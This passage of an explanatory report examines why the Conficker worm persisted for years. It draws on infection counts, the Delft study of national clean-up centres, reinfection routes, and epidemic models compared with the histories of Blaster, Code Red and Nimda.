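This is good evidence that the worm was still active, but poor evidence of how many machines it was running on. Trend Micro may have gained customers, and a few infected machines on a hospital network could have kept setting off the same alarms for months. The steep fall before 2014 is also suspect, because Trend Micro gives the 2014 and 2015 figures in a sentence about its large and small business customers. Those figures may therefore leave out home users whom the earlier totals included. If so, part of the apparent fall from 1.8 million came from a change in what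 the company counted.

Hong Kong provides a better test because the unit seems to have stayed the same. In a 2014 report, HKCERT already measured a botnet by its highest daily count. It counted 565 Conficker addresses in the first quarter of 2019 and 179 in the last quarter of 2023. The most recent figure is 130, from HKCERT's *香港保安觀察報告2024年第三季* (2024), the Chinese edition of its report for the third quarter of 2024.

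Between the first and the last of these, Hong Kong's count fell by about 23% a year. The slowest countries in the Delft study, which did not include Hong Kong, had about the same rate. At the study's median rate, about 43 addresses would have been left by late 2024. The decline also came in steps. The count barely moved between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, then fell by 22.6% in three months.

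These are small numbers from one city, and HKCERT's sources may have changed. Its count for Sality, another old piece of malware, jumped from 18 at the end of 2023 to 390 less than a year later, and better data seems a likelier explanation than a sudden outbreak. Conficker's count shows no such jump. In early 2019 HKCERT was working with internet providers to remove several botnets, but Conficker was not among those it named, so the figures probably show how the number of infections changes without a special effort to remove them.

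Hong Kong has about one-thousandth of the world's population. If the worldwide botnet had followed the median curve from a million machines in 2014, fewer than 10,000 would have remained by August 2024, and Hong Kong would have had more than 1% of them. At the slow rate, about 76,000 would have remained, and Hong Kong's share would have been 0.17%. The 0.17% share is much more believable for a wealthy city, though addresses don't correspond exactly to machines.

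The later figures fit a decline of around 23% a year better than one of 37%, and they show no sign that the decline has sped up. At 23% a year, about 43,000 machines worldwide would still be infected in October 2026, compared with about 3,500 at the median rate of 37%. Both estimates start from the rough total of a million, so either could be several times too high or too low.

Fewer people are likely to keep counting as the numbers shrink. Jisc (2014), which runs the network that British universities use, switched off its own Conficker monitoring that February because it was producing only "a handful of alerts each day" and was no longer worth the effort. Jisc kept passing on reports from outside sources such as Shadowserver. If those sources stopped as well, the count would fall to zero while the worm went on running. Even a sinkhole left running would miss machines behind strict firewalls,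 computers that are rarely turned on, and networks with no internet connection, so an end to the calls it received would not prove that the last copy was gone.

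## Why did machines stay infected when the patch and removal tools were free?

Conficker gave the owners of infected computers few signs that anything was wrong, so they had little reason to use the free tools. Several countries therefore set up national clean-up centres, which worked with internet providers to find customers with infected machines and help them remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues measured Conficker's decline in each country, mainly to find out whether these centres worked, and found no evidence that they did.

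### The test of the national centres

Six countries had a programme by late 2011, according to an OECD list that Asghari and colleagues used: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Germany's internet industry association, eco, opened the German centre, Botfrei, in 2010 with some government money. Botfrei identified people with infected computers, informed them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools, an online forum and a call centre.

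If such centres worked, infections should have fallen faster in the countries that had them. Asghari and colleagues compared the decay rates of the two groups with a rank-sum test, which ranks all the countries from slowest to fastest and checks whether one group ranks unusually high or low. Because the test uses only the order, a single extreme country such as Belarus can't decide the outcome. The result was p = 0.54, which means that if the centres had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 54% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5% before they claim an effect.

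With so few centres, however, the test could detect only a large benefit and could have missed a modest one. Comparing each of the six countries with each of the other 56 gives 336 pairs. For p to fall below 0.05, the country with a centre would have had to clean up faster in about three-quarters of those pairs. A p-value of 0.54 corresponds to a split of about 58% to 42%, in one direction or the other.

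Timing also limits what the result can show. Staff at eco told Asghari and colleagues that much of the German response to Conficker came before Botfrei opened. The Dutch entry on the list referred to voluntary programmes at the two largest providers, KPN and Ziggo, because a joint national programme came later. Still, Botfrei bases its claims of success on website visits, clean-ups performed and a general fall in German malware, and a fall in one country proves little when infections were falling everywhere.

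### Did the providers act?

Asghari and colleagues considered whether the centres had missed infections in companies, universities and government offices by working mostly with retail internet providers. In 2010, the retail providers' networks held most of the infected addresses in every country with a centre, from 64% in Japan to 89% in Germany. But shared addresses and company firewalls probably make the logs understate the share of infections in companies, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the centres were working with the right networks.

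Participants in the German and Dutch programmes said they had included Conficker in their work and sent the sinkhole data to providers, which is evidence against the possibility that the centres left it out.

That leaves the possibility that providers received the data and did little with it. Asghari and colleagues thought this could be right, because the defenders had already cut off Conficker's makers and a provider might see little risk in the remaining infections. They argued that this would still count against the centres, whose job was to get providers and customers to act.

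Internet providers had reason not to contact infected customers, because doing so costs money and largely benefits other people. Finland's largest provider, TeliaSonera, needed an average of 40 minutes per customer to clean up after another botnet, Rustock, according to the security company Halock. At that pace, cleaning up a million Conficker infections would take one person working full time about 370 years.

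The Dutch case hints at what determined providers could do. Retail providers' networks held 72% of the country's infected addresses in 2010 and 37% in 2013. No other country with a centre showed a similar shift. KPN and Ziggo's own programmes are a plausible cause, although the figures can't rule out others.

### Piracy and weak digital skills

The number of infections at the peak varied far more between countries than the speed of clean-up did. Some of this came from the choice of software, since countries where more people used Windows XP and Vista had higher peaks. To remove that effect, Asghari and colleagues divided each country's peak by the share of computers running those two systems. They then tested whether two national characteristics could explain the remaining differences:

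$$\log(\text{peak per vulnerable user}) = \alpha + \beta_1 \cdot \text{ICT development} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{piracy} + \varepsilon$$

ICT development is an index from the International Telecommunication Union that combines internet access, use and skills. Piracy is the estimated share of software that people use without a licence. The error term, *ε*, is whatever the two factors don't explain. Asghari and colleagues scaled both factors so that one unit is two standard deviations, the distance from a country one standard deviation below the average to a country one standard deviation above it.

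At the peak, a country with high piracy had about 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as one with low piracy and the same level of development (the coefficient was 1.7 on a log scale, and e^1.7 ≈ 5.5). The peak was about 2.2 times as high in a less developed country as in a more developed one with the same piracy rate (coefficient −0.78). Both estimates are rough, and the standard errors give ranges of about 3 to 9 times for piracy and 1.3 to 3.7 times for development. Together, the two factors accounted for 78% of the variation in the logarithm of the peak.

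Piracy could raise infections because people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates, fearing that an update would disable their software. This also stopped the Malicious Software Removal Tool, which Microsoft sends out with its updates and which cleans common infections automatically. But piracy, low development and poverty go together, so the equation cannot show how much of the effect would disappear if people bought licences.

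These results explain how many machines caught the worm, but only indirectly how long they stayed infected. Asghari and colleagues conclude that development and piracy influenced both the spread and the clean-up of Conficker, but they ran this regression on peak height alone. Peak height is relevant to persistence because the peak came two years after the patch. A machine that was still vulnerable by then had gone without updates for a long time, and its owner was unlikely to start maintaining it soon.

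### Old computers that nobody replaced

Infected computers that are never cleaned are eventually thrown away. Asghari and colleagues therefore compared the decline of Conficker with the decline in the use of Windows XP and Vista between January 2011 and June 2013. They took the usage figures from StatCounter, a company that records visits to about three million websites. Countries that moved to newer systems faster also tended to lose Conficker faster, but the correlation was weak (0.26).

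In many countries the worm declined more slowly than use of the old systems did. Asghari and colleagues took this to mean that people with infected computers were less likely than the average user to upgrade, which is consistent with those computers being neglected.

But part of the gap could have other causes. The decay rates are net of new infections, so the worm would have outlasted the old systems to some extent even if infected and uninfected machines had been retired at the same rate. StatCounter also counts only computers that people use to browse the web, so it misses old office servers that nobody browses with, though infected ones may still contact the sinkhole every day.

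Upgrading to Windows 7, which never had the 2008 flaw, did not end the danger either, because the worm could still try to get in with passwords.

### Machines that caught the worm again

Microsoft examined how the worm was still getting around in volume 12 of its *Security Intelligence Report*, published in April 2012. It used three weeks of data from computers that ran its security software and whose owners had agreed to share reports. Of all the incidents, 60% involved passwords or the access rights of a logged-in user, and 20% used the original flaw. Another 15% were infections that were already on the computer when somebody installed the security software. The remaining 6% were attempts through Autorun, the Windows feature that opens USB drives automatically. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

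Most of these incidents were blocked attempts, so the breakdown shows how the worm tried to get in, not how the surviving infections began. Microsoft's press release (Microsoft, 2012) blurred this distinction by attributing 92% of Conficker "infections" in organisations to weak or stolen passwords and 8% to unpatched flaws, although the full report's figures for business computers are for blocked attempts.

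The routes differed sharply between offices and homes:

| Blocked attempts on | Passwords or user's access | The 2008 flaw | Autorun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business computers, Windows XP | 88% | 12% | None |
| Business computers, Windows 7 | 100% | None | None |
| Home computers, Windows XP | 46% | 51% | 3% |
| Home computers, Windows 7 | 85% | None | 15% |

The 51% is the most informative figure for home users, because Microsoft's software recorded this kind of attack only after the worm had exploited the flaw and was trying to transfer its code. So these home computers had up-to-date antivirus software but lacked a patch more than two years old.

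In offices the patch had mostly worked, but the worm could still reinfect machines through passwords. It could use the access rights of whoever was logged in to an infected machine, so an administrator who signed in to repair one machine could expose others. When a password attack succeeded, the worm left a scheduled task on the machine that regularly tried to reinfect it. If someone deleted the worm's file but not the task, the worm would come back.

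Shared folders caused a similar cycle. Antivirus software on a server would clean a folder, and then an infected office computer with permission to write to it would put the worm back. Microsoft advised administrators to create a shared folder open to everybody as a trap and record which computers wrote to it. The source was often a backup server, because many organisations relaxed security on those machines to keep them fast. These servers kept copying the worm onto clean ones, which fits Joffe's observation that companies vanished from the sinkhole logs and then returned.

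Microsoft's totals suggest how persistent these attacks were. Microsoft reported about 220 million detections over two and a half years in the press release, but fewer than two million computers reported the worm each quarter, so each must have reported it more than ten times a quarter on average. According to Microsoft's summary of the report's key findings, Conficker was significantly more common on computers in business networks than on others. Microsoft also wrote in a blog post about the report that many of its customers had been "struggling to eradicate it".

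### Ignored warnings and equipment that is hard to patch

Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that they had notified customers about Conficker on their own initiative. Some customers repeatedly ignored the messages, while others cleaned their computers and soon caught the worm again. Licensing rules prevented the providers from handing out a removal tool themselves, so they sent customers to several websites, which confused some of them. Both providers still had fairly low infection peaks, which Asghari and colleagues took as a sign that the effort helped.

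In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* (August 2015), Asghari described a provider that had contacted the same customer 36 times. Each time, the customer claimed to have removed the worm, but it came back. The customer may have been telling the truth, since an infected USB drive or a second computer in the house could have reinfected the computer.

Other machines have no user who could respond to a message. The Rendon Group reported in 2010 that Conficker had infected computers connected to hospital medical equipment. These computers were on the internet without proper patches, and after staff cleaned them, USB drives reinfected them. The group recommended that regulators review the rules for patching medical equipment and for using USB drives with it. Hospitals can't update these computers as freely as office PCs, because an update could interfere with a device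 that patients depend on.

Factory machinery with a built-in Windows computer would pose the same problem, but there is less evidence for it. Asghari suggested in 2015 that some of the remaining infections might be on embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) that were rarely updated or had been abandoned. He had no data to confirm this, because a sinkhole log records an address but not the type of machine using it. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the last infections are in hospitals or factories.

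### The easy cases go first

A selection effect makes the average infected machine harder to clean as the total shrinks. Computers that update themselves drop out early, as do those whose owners act on a provider's warning. The machines that remain are more likely to belong to people who ignore warnings, to sit on networks that keep reinfecting them, or to have been forgotten. Senki's archive warns network operators that a Conficker infection is a sign of "really old and infected systems" still running. Asghari told CIO that the people who remained infected "might remain infected forever".

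A serious objection to this account is that the counts fell at a nearly constant rate until the logs ended in 2014. If the easiest cases had been leaving first, that rate should have dropped over the years.

Most infected machines may already have been neglected ones when infections peaked, because quick and careful owners had long since installed the patch. These machines may then have disappeared mostly when the hardware broke or the owner bought a new computer, which happens at a fairly steady rate.

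A slowdown could also be too gradual to notice in a few years of data. In the earlier example of an even mixture of fast and slow places, the yearly loss falls only from 37% in the first year to 29% in the fourth. Later figures from Hong Kong and DomainTools suggest a slower decline after 2014, but neither is precise enough to confirm it. Selection is therefore a strong explanation of who was still infected, but a weaker basis for predicting how quickly clean-up slows.

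### Finland's exception

Finland kept its infection rates low throughout these years. Conficker reached the country in early 2009, and according to NCSC-FI, the national cyber security centre, it made the number of automatic warnings "skyrocket". The warnings came from Autoreporter, which has been in use since 2006 and covers all the country's networks, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency. The national response team, the telecoms regulator and the main providers were therefore already working together before the worm appeared, whereas Botfrei opened more than a year after the outbreak.

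Autoreporter collects reports of malicious traffic from security projects around the world, identifies the Finnish network each one concerns and alerts its operator, who notifies the customer. Erka Koivunen of Finland's national response team explained the results in a Microsoft report on the first half of 2009. He wrote that network administrators saw quick action as in their own interest because it saved helpdesk costs and raised customers' confidence, and that infected computers "get treated fast or risk losing connectivity".

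The threat of disconnection reaches people who ignore letters, because a lost internet connection is harder to ignore than 36 messages about a worm they can't see. Disconnecting a machine from the internet contains the worm but doesn't remove it, so it can still spread to other computers in the same building.

Data from Microsoft's removal tool gives a rough measure of how infection rates differed between countries. In the last quarter of 2010, the tool cleaned 2.3 computers for every 1,000 times it ran in Finland, against 5.3 in Germany (Dunn, 2011). For 2011, Dark Reading's *Microsoft Studies 10 Years Of Malware And Threats* gives just over one per 1,000 runs in Finland, about ten worldwide and 20 in South Korea, which had a national centre. These figures cover all common malware, not only Conficker, and leave out computers on which the tool didn't run, such as those whose updates Conficker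 had switched off.

Finland's system doesn't fully explain its low infection rate, because the country is also rich and well connected, and such countries tended to have low infection peaks. Asghari told CIO that Norway and Sweden had also kept Conficker under control without a special programme. But Microsoft studied four countries with little malware, including Finland, and found that internet providers in all of them watched for suspicious traffic, contacted customers early and disconnected them if necessary, according to Computerwoche's *Nations with low malware rates have better ISPs*. Germany was one of the four, so this approach did not depend on starting as early as Finland did.

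Early action seems to have kept the number of neglected, infected machines in Finland small, but the sinkholes were still receiving connections from Finnish addresses in 2013. Of those addresses, 69% belonged to retail internet providers, the companies best placed to disconnect the infected machines.

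## Do epidemic models predict that a worm dies out?

The projections of when Conficker's last infection would disappear assumed that the number of infected machines would keep falling by the same percentage every year. That may not hold, because the measured decay rates are net of new infections. If new infections caught up with removals, the number of infected machines would stop falling before it reached zero. Epidemiologists have long modelled this balance for diseases, and researchers at IBM began applying their equations to computers in the early 1990s.

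### A model with reinfection

The simplest useful model sorts machines into two groups, infected ones and healthy ones that the worm could infect. A cleaned machine goes back to the healthy group and can catch the worm again, like an office computer whose owner removed Conficker but kept a weak password. The number of infected machines then changes as follows:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I\left(1 - \frac{I}{N}\right) - \delta I$$

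*I* is the number of infected machines at time *t*, and *N* is the number of machines the worm could infect, including those already infected. The infection rate *β* is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect in a year if all the others were healthy. The removal rate *δ* is the rate at which owners clean infected machines, so an infection lasts 1/*δ* years on average. The term 1 − *I*/*N* is the share of machines that are still healthy, and it is included because attacking an infected machine causes no new infection. *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, by Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, describes how Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM used this equation for computer viruses, with *β* split into a rate per connection and the average number of connections per machine.

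When few machines are infected, *I*/*N* is close to zero and the equation simplifies to d*I*/d*t* = (*β* − *δ*)*I*. The number of infections grows if *β* is larger than *δ* and falls if *β* is smaller, so the threshold is *β*/*δ* = 1. This ratio is the number of machines that one infected machine infects, on average, before somebody cleans it.

Above the threshold, growth slows as more attacks hit machines that are already infected. It stops when new infections equal removals, which happens when *β*(1 − *I*/*N*) = *δ*. The steady level is therefore *I* = *N*(1 − *δ*/*β*).

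Suppose a worm can infect a million machines, an infection lasts two years on average (*δ* = 0.5) and *β* is 0.625. The ratio is 1.25, and the steady level is 1,000,000 × (1 − 0.8) = 200,000 machines. If owners cleaned their machines 20% faster (*δ* = 0.6), the level would drop to 40,000. If they cleaned them more than 25% faster, the ratio would fall below 1 and the worm would start to disappear. A small improvement in cleaning therefore cuts the total sharply near the threshold but barely changes it far above.

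### Dying out by chance

In this equation, a worm above the threshold stays at its steady level forever. Real machines come in whole numbers, and people clean them at irregular times, so the number of infected machines can in principle fall to zero by chance. The worm then stays extinct unless someone reintroduces it. Chakrabarti and colleagues point out that such a population is certain to reach zero eventually, but the wait could be as long as the age of the universe.

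Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*, worked out the average wait. Writing *R* for *β*/*δ*, their result for a worm above the threshold is approximately

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\delta} \cdot \frac{R}{(R-1)^2}\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{N}}\; e^{N(\ln R \,-\, 1 \,+\, 1/R)}$$

The number of machines is in the exponent, so it soon affects the worm's average survival time more than anything else does. At the example's rates, the worm would survive for an average of nearly half a million years in a network of 500 vulnerable machines and about 36 billion years in one of 1,000. Exactly at the threshold, the average survival time grows only with the square root of *N*, and below it only with the logarithm of *N*. The table applies these results to the million-machine example, with *β* fixed at 0.625. The last row starts from 200,000 infected machines.

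| Removal rate *δ* | *β*/*δ* | Steady level | Average time until the worm dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 1.25 | 200,000 | A number of years with about 10,000 digits |
| 0.6 a year | 1.04 | 40,000 | A number of years with about 360 digits |
| 0.625 a year | 1 | None | About 3,200 years |
| 1 a year | 0.625 | None | About 31 years |

With ten times as many machines, the wait in the last row would grow by only six years. The huge numbers in the first two rows mean that above the threshold, chance alone will not end a large outbreak. They are not forecasts, since no network keeps the same machines for even a century.

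Chance matters much more when only a few machines are infected. At a ratio of 1.25, a worm that starts on a single machine becomes established only about one time in five. Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013), in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, showed that in an outbreak below the threshold, the number of infections follows a smooth curve for most of the decline, then fluctuates randomly before reaching zero. This random phase begins at around 1/(1 − *R*) infections, which is about ten if new infections replace 90% of those removed and about 100 if they replace 99%. Brightwell and colleagues found that smooth curves fitted the last stages of smallpox and polio poorly, but they call this support for their theory tentative.

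Their formula implies that a worm that reinfects machines dies out sooner, on average, than one that doesn't, if both start at the same size and decline at the same net rate. Suppose a worm infects a million machines and declines at a net rate of 0.47 a year, Conficker's median. It lasts about 31 years on average if it never reinfects anything, but about 27 if it replaces 80% of the infections it loses, because faster turnover makes the last few copies likely to disappear by chance sooner. But reinfection delays extinction when it is concentrated in particular places. A hospital network where the worm spreads as fast as staff can clean could keep it alive long after it had vanished elsewhere.

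### The floor that old copies create

All these results assume that nobody brings the worm back from outside. With Conficker, people did so whenever they plugged in an infected USB drive or restored an infected backup. If *r* machines a year catch the worm this way, and *γ* is the net removal rate, the equation for a small infected population becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = r - \gamma I$$

The number of infections now settles at *r*/*γ* instead of zero, where *r* is the number of reintroductions a year and *γ* is the net removal rate. With 1,000 reintroductions a year and a removal rate of 0.47, that is about 2,100 machines. At 0.26, the rate in the countries where Conficker declined most slowly, it is about 3,800. The 1,000 is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured how often old copies restart the worm.

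In the ordinary decline from a million infections, a floor of 2,100 would not be noticeable for roughly 13 years. The sinkhole logs end less than four years after the typical country's peak, so they can't show whether Conficker has such a floor.

Even very rare reintroductions keep the worm from dying out for good. With one a year and no other spread, about two machines would be infected on average, and at any given moment there would be roughly a 12% chance that none was. A check at such a moment would find no running copy, but the worm would be back within a year or so. Faster clean-up lowers the average, but it reaches zero only if the reintroductions stop, either because the old drives and backups are gone or because no vulnerable machines are left.

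IBM's researchers saw the same process in companies. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes viruses that keep entering an organisation from the rest of the world through a leaky boundary. A company can clean every machine it owns and still have a new incident a few months later.

### Why old viruses lingered at low levels

White and colleagues studied viruses using six years of records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly at large American companies. Unlike worms, viruses attach themselves to programs or disks and spread when people share them. Thousands of viruses existed for the DOS operating system, but fewer than 10% had ever turned up in a real incident. The successful ones spread over months or years, then levelled off after infecting only a small percentage of computers.

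The threshold explains the failures well, since a virus that people remove faster than it spreads never becomes common. The low plateaus are harder to explain. In the simple model, a virus that levels off at 0.1% of machines must have a ratio of about 1.001, while one with a ratio of 1.1 would infect 9%. It is unlikely that so many different viruses would all be just above the threshold.

Kephart and White gave their own explanation in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993). People mostly exchanged disks and software with a small circle of colleagues, which slowed the spread. Well-run companies also checked neighbouring machines whenever they found an infected one, a response Kephart and White called a "kill signal".

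In 2001, the physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani proposed a different answer in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, which analysed records of 814 viruses collected by the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* between 1996 and 2000. Many strains vanished within two months, but the survivors died off slowly, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for some types and six to nine for others. Antivirus software could usually detect a new virus within days or weeks, so Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that a virus's lifetime depended more on when people took precautions than on when a remedy became available. Conficker's lifetime likewise depended more on when people installed the patch than on when it was released.

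They thought the missing ingredient was the shape of the network. In a scale-free network, most machines have a few links, but a small number, called hubs, have thousands. A hub is easy to infect because it has so many neighbours, and once infected it passes the virus to many of them. If somebody cleans it, one of those neighbours soon infects it again. In simulations of up to 8.5 million machines, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found no threshold at all. However slowly a virus spread, some infections remained, at a level of about

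$$\rho \approx 2e^{-1/(m\lambda)}$$

Here *ρ* is the infected share of machines, *m* is the number of links each new machine makes when it joins (three in the paper's simulations), and *λ*, the spreading rate, is the infection rate along one link divided by the removal rate. The formula gives an infected share of about 7% at *λ* = 0.1 and about 0.25% at *λ* = 0.05. If every machine had the average number of links, six, the threshold would be 1/6, and a virus with either value would die out. A wide range of spreading rates therefore leads to low but lasting levels of infection, so the rate doesn't have to be just above a threshold.

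### Does this apply to a worm?

Real networks are finite, and a threshold of exactly zero requires an infinite one. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived a threshold for any finite network, equal to one divided by the largest eigenvalue of its adjacency matrix, the table that records which machines are linked. This eigenvalue measures how well the network carries an infection. If every machine has six links, the eigenvalue is 6. One hub with 10,000 links raises it to at least 100, which lowers the threshold to 0.01 or less. The Chakrabarti proof treats the infections of neighbouring machines as independent, but Ganesh, Massoulié and Towsley, in *The Effect of Network Topology on the Spread of Epidemics*, reached the same threshold by a different method. In a finite network, hubs make a virus much harder to eradicate but not impossible.

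The result also depends on reinfection. Lloyd, who had studied the same problem with May, told eWeek for *Under the Microscope* that the physicists' model let a machine catch the virus again after it had been cleaned. Cleaning and permanently patching a computer removes it from the network of machines the virus can infect, so a patched hub can't keep restarting the outbreak.

The physicists' network also never changes once it is built, as *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) points out, whereas people replace their computers every few years. White and colleagues found that this replacement affected which viruses became common worldwide more than antivirus software did. The Stoned virus, for example, started out on 5.25-inch disks and could spread only through a PC's main floppy drive, so it declined as new PCs came with 3.5-inch drives. In 1994, the IBM team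 predicted from such changes that viruses in a disk's startup sector would become more common and those in program files rarer, and both predictions came true.

For Conficker, though, the main difficulty is how the worm found its victims. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had in mind e-mail attachments and floppy disks, which travel between people who know each other. Conficker A tried random internet addresses, so an infected machine needed no link to its next victim, and a computer with thousands of contacts was no more likely to be hit than one with none. The simple model without hubs describes this spread better, but *β* has to rise and fall with *N*, because a random probe succeeds more often when there are more vulnerable machines.

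In the earlier example, with a million vulnerable machines and a ratio of 1.25, *β* would fall from 0.625 to 0.5, the same as *δ*, if patches and new computers reduced the number of vulnerable machines to 800,000. Any further reduction would make the worm decline, even though hundreds of thousands of machines could still catch it. Vaccination campaigns rely on the same effect, which epidemiologists call herd immunity.

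Version B weakened this protection by also spreading through USB drives and shared folders. Within an office, it tried every machine it could reach, so its spread there did not depend on how many computers were vulnerable elsewhere. Conficker therefore combined random scanning with local outbreaks, and neither model covers both.

### Why the Delft study did without these models

With constant rates, the reinfection model can't produce the curve that Asghari and colleagues measured. In the model, the number of infections either rises to a plateau and stays there or falls from the start, whereas Conficker's rose for about two years and then fell. To reproduce this, the rates or the number of vulnerable machines must change over time.

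Asghari and colleagues also tried the SIR (susceptible, infected, removed) model, in which a cleaned machine becomes immune. It does produce a rise and a fall, and it fitted the data reasonably well. But it rules out reinfection, which was a major problem for some companies, so its parameters would not have had their intended meaning. Both models also assume constant rates. Earlier researchers had applied such models to a few weeks of the Code Red and Slammer worms, where that assumption is easier to defend than over six years.

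More complicated models drop some of these assumptions by adding quantities that nobody can observe directly. Several combinations of parameter values often fit the same data equally well, and in some countries this happened even with the basic SIR model. Asghari and colleagues considered this acceptable for predicting an outbreak, but it made the models unsuitable for comparing clean-up rates between countries, which was their goal.

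Two botnets can shrink at the same rate but respond differently to the same countermeasure. In two hypothetical botnets, the number of infections falls by 37% a year and most vulnerable machines are healthy. In botnet A, an infection lasts two years on average and the worm hardly spreads (*δ* = 0.5, *β* = 0.03). In botnet B, owners clean their machines after about five months on average, but new infections replace most of those removed (*δ* = 2.5, *β* = 2.03). A sinkhole would record the same decline for both. If defenders blocked all new infections, botnet A would shrink by 39% a year and botnet B by 92%. If owners instead cleaned their machines a tenth faster, the yearly decline would be about 41% for botnet A and 51% for botnet B.

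The models are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting when the last infection will occur. They can also help to decide which machines to protect first. According to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), immunising 20% of the hubs in a growing scale-free network is enough to prevent an infection from spreading. This approach does not work against a worm that scans at random.

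Defenders against Conficker would have needed to know how often cleaned machines were reinfected in order to choose between blocking the worm's spread and cleaning machines faster. They couldn't get this from the sinkhole logs, which show only the net change in infections.

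## How long have other worms lasted?

Conficker was still active in Hong Kong in 2024, almost 16 years after it appeared. Other famous worms have lasted from a few days to more than nine years. In the table, "last good evidence" is the latest date at which somebody measured or credibly reported activity, so a worm may have stayed active for years after that date.

| Worm | First seen | Last good evidence of activity | What ended or sustained it | Evidence that it is gone |
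|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 2 November 1988 | November 1988 | Administrators cleaned a small network within days | Strong, because its hosts are obsolete |
| Code Red | 12 July 2001 | May 2002 | Wrong clocks and new unpatched servers sustained it | Indirect |
| Code Red II | 4 August 2001 | Autumn 2001, or May 2002 by one account | Built-in end date | Indirect |
| Nimda | 18 September 2001 | May 2002 | Many routes of infection and new unpatched servers sustained it | Indirect |
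| Slammer | 25 January 2003 | March 2011, possibly late 2016 | Neglected servers sustained it, and nobody knows why it collapsed | Strong for the public internet |
| Blaster | 11 August 2003 | 2005 | It moved to new machines until newer versions of Windows kept it out | Indirect |
| Welchia | 18 August 2003 | Late 2003 | Built-in end date | Weak, mostly its own code |
| Witty | 19 March 2004 | March 2004 | It wrecked the machines it ran on | Fairly strong |
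| Conficker | November 2008 | Third quarter of 2024 | Neglected machines and reinfection sustain it | Still active |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Second quarter of 2026 | Unpatched machines and altered copies sustain it | Still active |

### Blaster's early fall and long tail

Blaster attacked a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched less than four weeks earlier, so defenders had about as much time to prepare as they did for Conficker. Blaster ran again whenever an infected computer restarted.

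Researchers at the University of Michigan tracked the Blaster worm with a network telescope, the same kind of instrument that recorded Conficker's outbreak. Their telescope covered about 16 million unused addresses, one in every 256 on the internet. They compared the August 2003 outbreak with two months of observations that began in August 2004.

In the first few hours, the number of infected addresses doubled about every nine minutes. It peaked at nearly 15,000 in one hour and about 106,000 in one day. Within eight hours of the outbreak it began to fall, and for about four days it halved every 12 hours as people patched or disconnected machines and networks blocked the traffic. At that rate, 106,000 infections would have fallen to one in just over eight days, but the decline stopped and the count stayed fairly level for months.

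A year after the outbreak, the telescope still recorded up to 4,100 infected addresses a day, about 4% of the peak. Over the two months, it recorded more than 200,000 different infected addresses. Because a computer's address can change, the researchers also counted blocks of 256 neighbouring addresses and found about 90,000 with at least one infection.

Microsoft had released a removal tool in January 2004 that deleted the worm and installed the patch. Millions of people downloaded it, and Microsoft said it cleaned eight million computers that month, yet the telescope's count barely changed. Eight million is about 75 times the largest number of addresses the telescope recorded in a day, and the researchers could not explain the gap.

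Of the address blocks infected in 2004, 73% had shown no infection during the 2003 outbreak. Some machines had probably just moved to another block, but when the researchers compared much larger blocks of 65,536 addresses, 37% were still new. They concluded that the worm had spread to new machines as owners cleaned or switched off the old ones. A worm can therefore persist for years even if no owner leaves a computer infected for that long.

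Two years after the Blaster outbreak, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies of the worm a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. Few came from computers with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, an update that turned the firewall on by default. Later counts are hard to find. Blaster is probably gone or nearly gone, but only because the systems it could infect have become rare.

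### Code Red, Nimda and unreliable clocks

Code Red infected web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. It stayed only in memory, so restarting a server removed the worm but did not fix the flaw it exploited. The version that spread widely was released on 19 July 2001. It was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC that day, which it did, and to start again on 1 August.

The outbreak might have ended there if every copy had stopped on time. But *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) explains that servers with inaccurate clocks kept the worm alive until 1 August, when it could spread everywhere again. In the early stages of the July outbreak, each infected server found about 1.8 new victims an hour, but in August it found only about 0.7. Because Code Red chose addresses at random, this meant that the number of vulnerable servers had dropped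 to a little under 40% of the July figure. Owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers in 11 days, but the worm still came back every month.

Code Red II used the same flaw as the original Code Red but was otherwise unrelated. Staniford and colleagues write that it "died by design" on 1 October 2001. In November, Song (2001) agreed in *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* that it was dead, although the original Code Red was still spreading. Six months later, *Aging Worms Still Crawl, Threaten Net* (Costello, 2002) quoted Song, of the security firm Arbor Networks, as saying that the number of machines infected with "Code Red 2" was growing every month.

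Computers with wrong clocks or an altered copy of the worm could have revived Code Red II. The article may also have confused it with the second version of the original Code Red, which Staniford and colleagues had seen grow stronger each month it returned. It is unclear which explanation is right, so Code Red II is only a qualified example of a built-in end date working.

Nimda had no known end date and at least five ways to spread, including e-mail attachments, shared folders and the back doors that Code Red II had left open. Arbor was still recording roughly five billion infection attempts a day in November 2001. Costello reported in May 2002 that Nimda infections were fairly level and that about five million addresses had carried one of the three worms since September. Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure said one of the main causes was new machines being connected to the internet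 without the patch. The telescope recorded the same replacement of hosts for Blaster.

Little evidence exists from later years. In February 2026 a member of the NANOG mailing list for network operators wrote that anyone monitoring an internet connection would still see Slammer, Nimda and Conficker scanning. John Kristoff (2026), a network researcher, replied that he would be very surprised if Nimda or Code Red were still around, but neither writer gave a count.

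### Slammer's unexplained collapse

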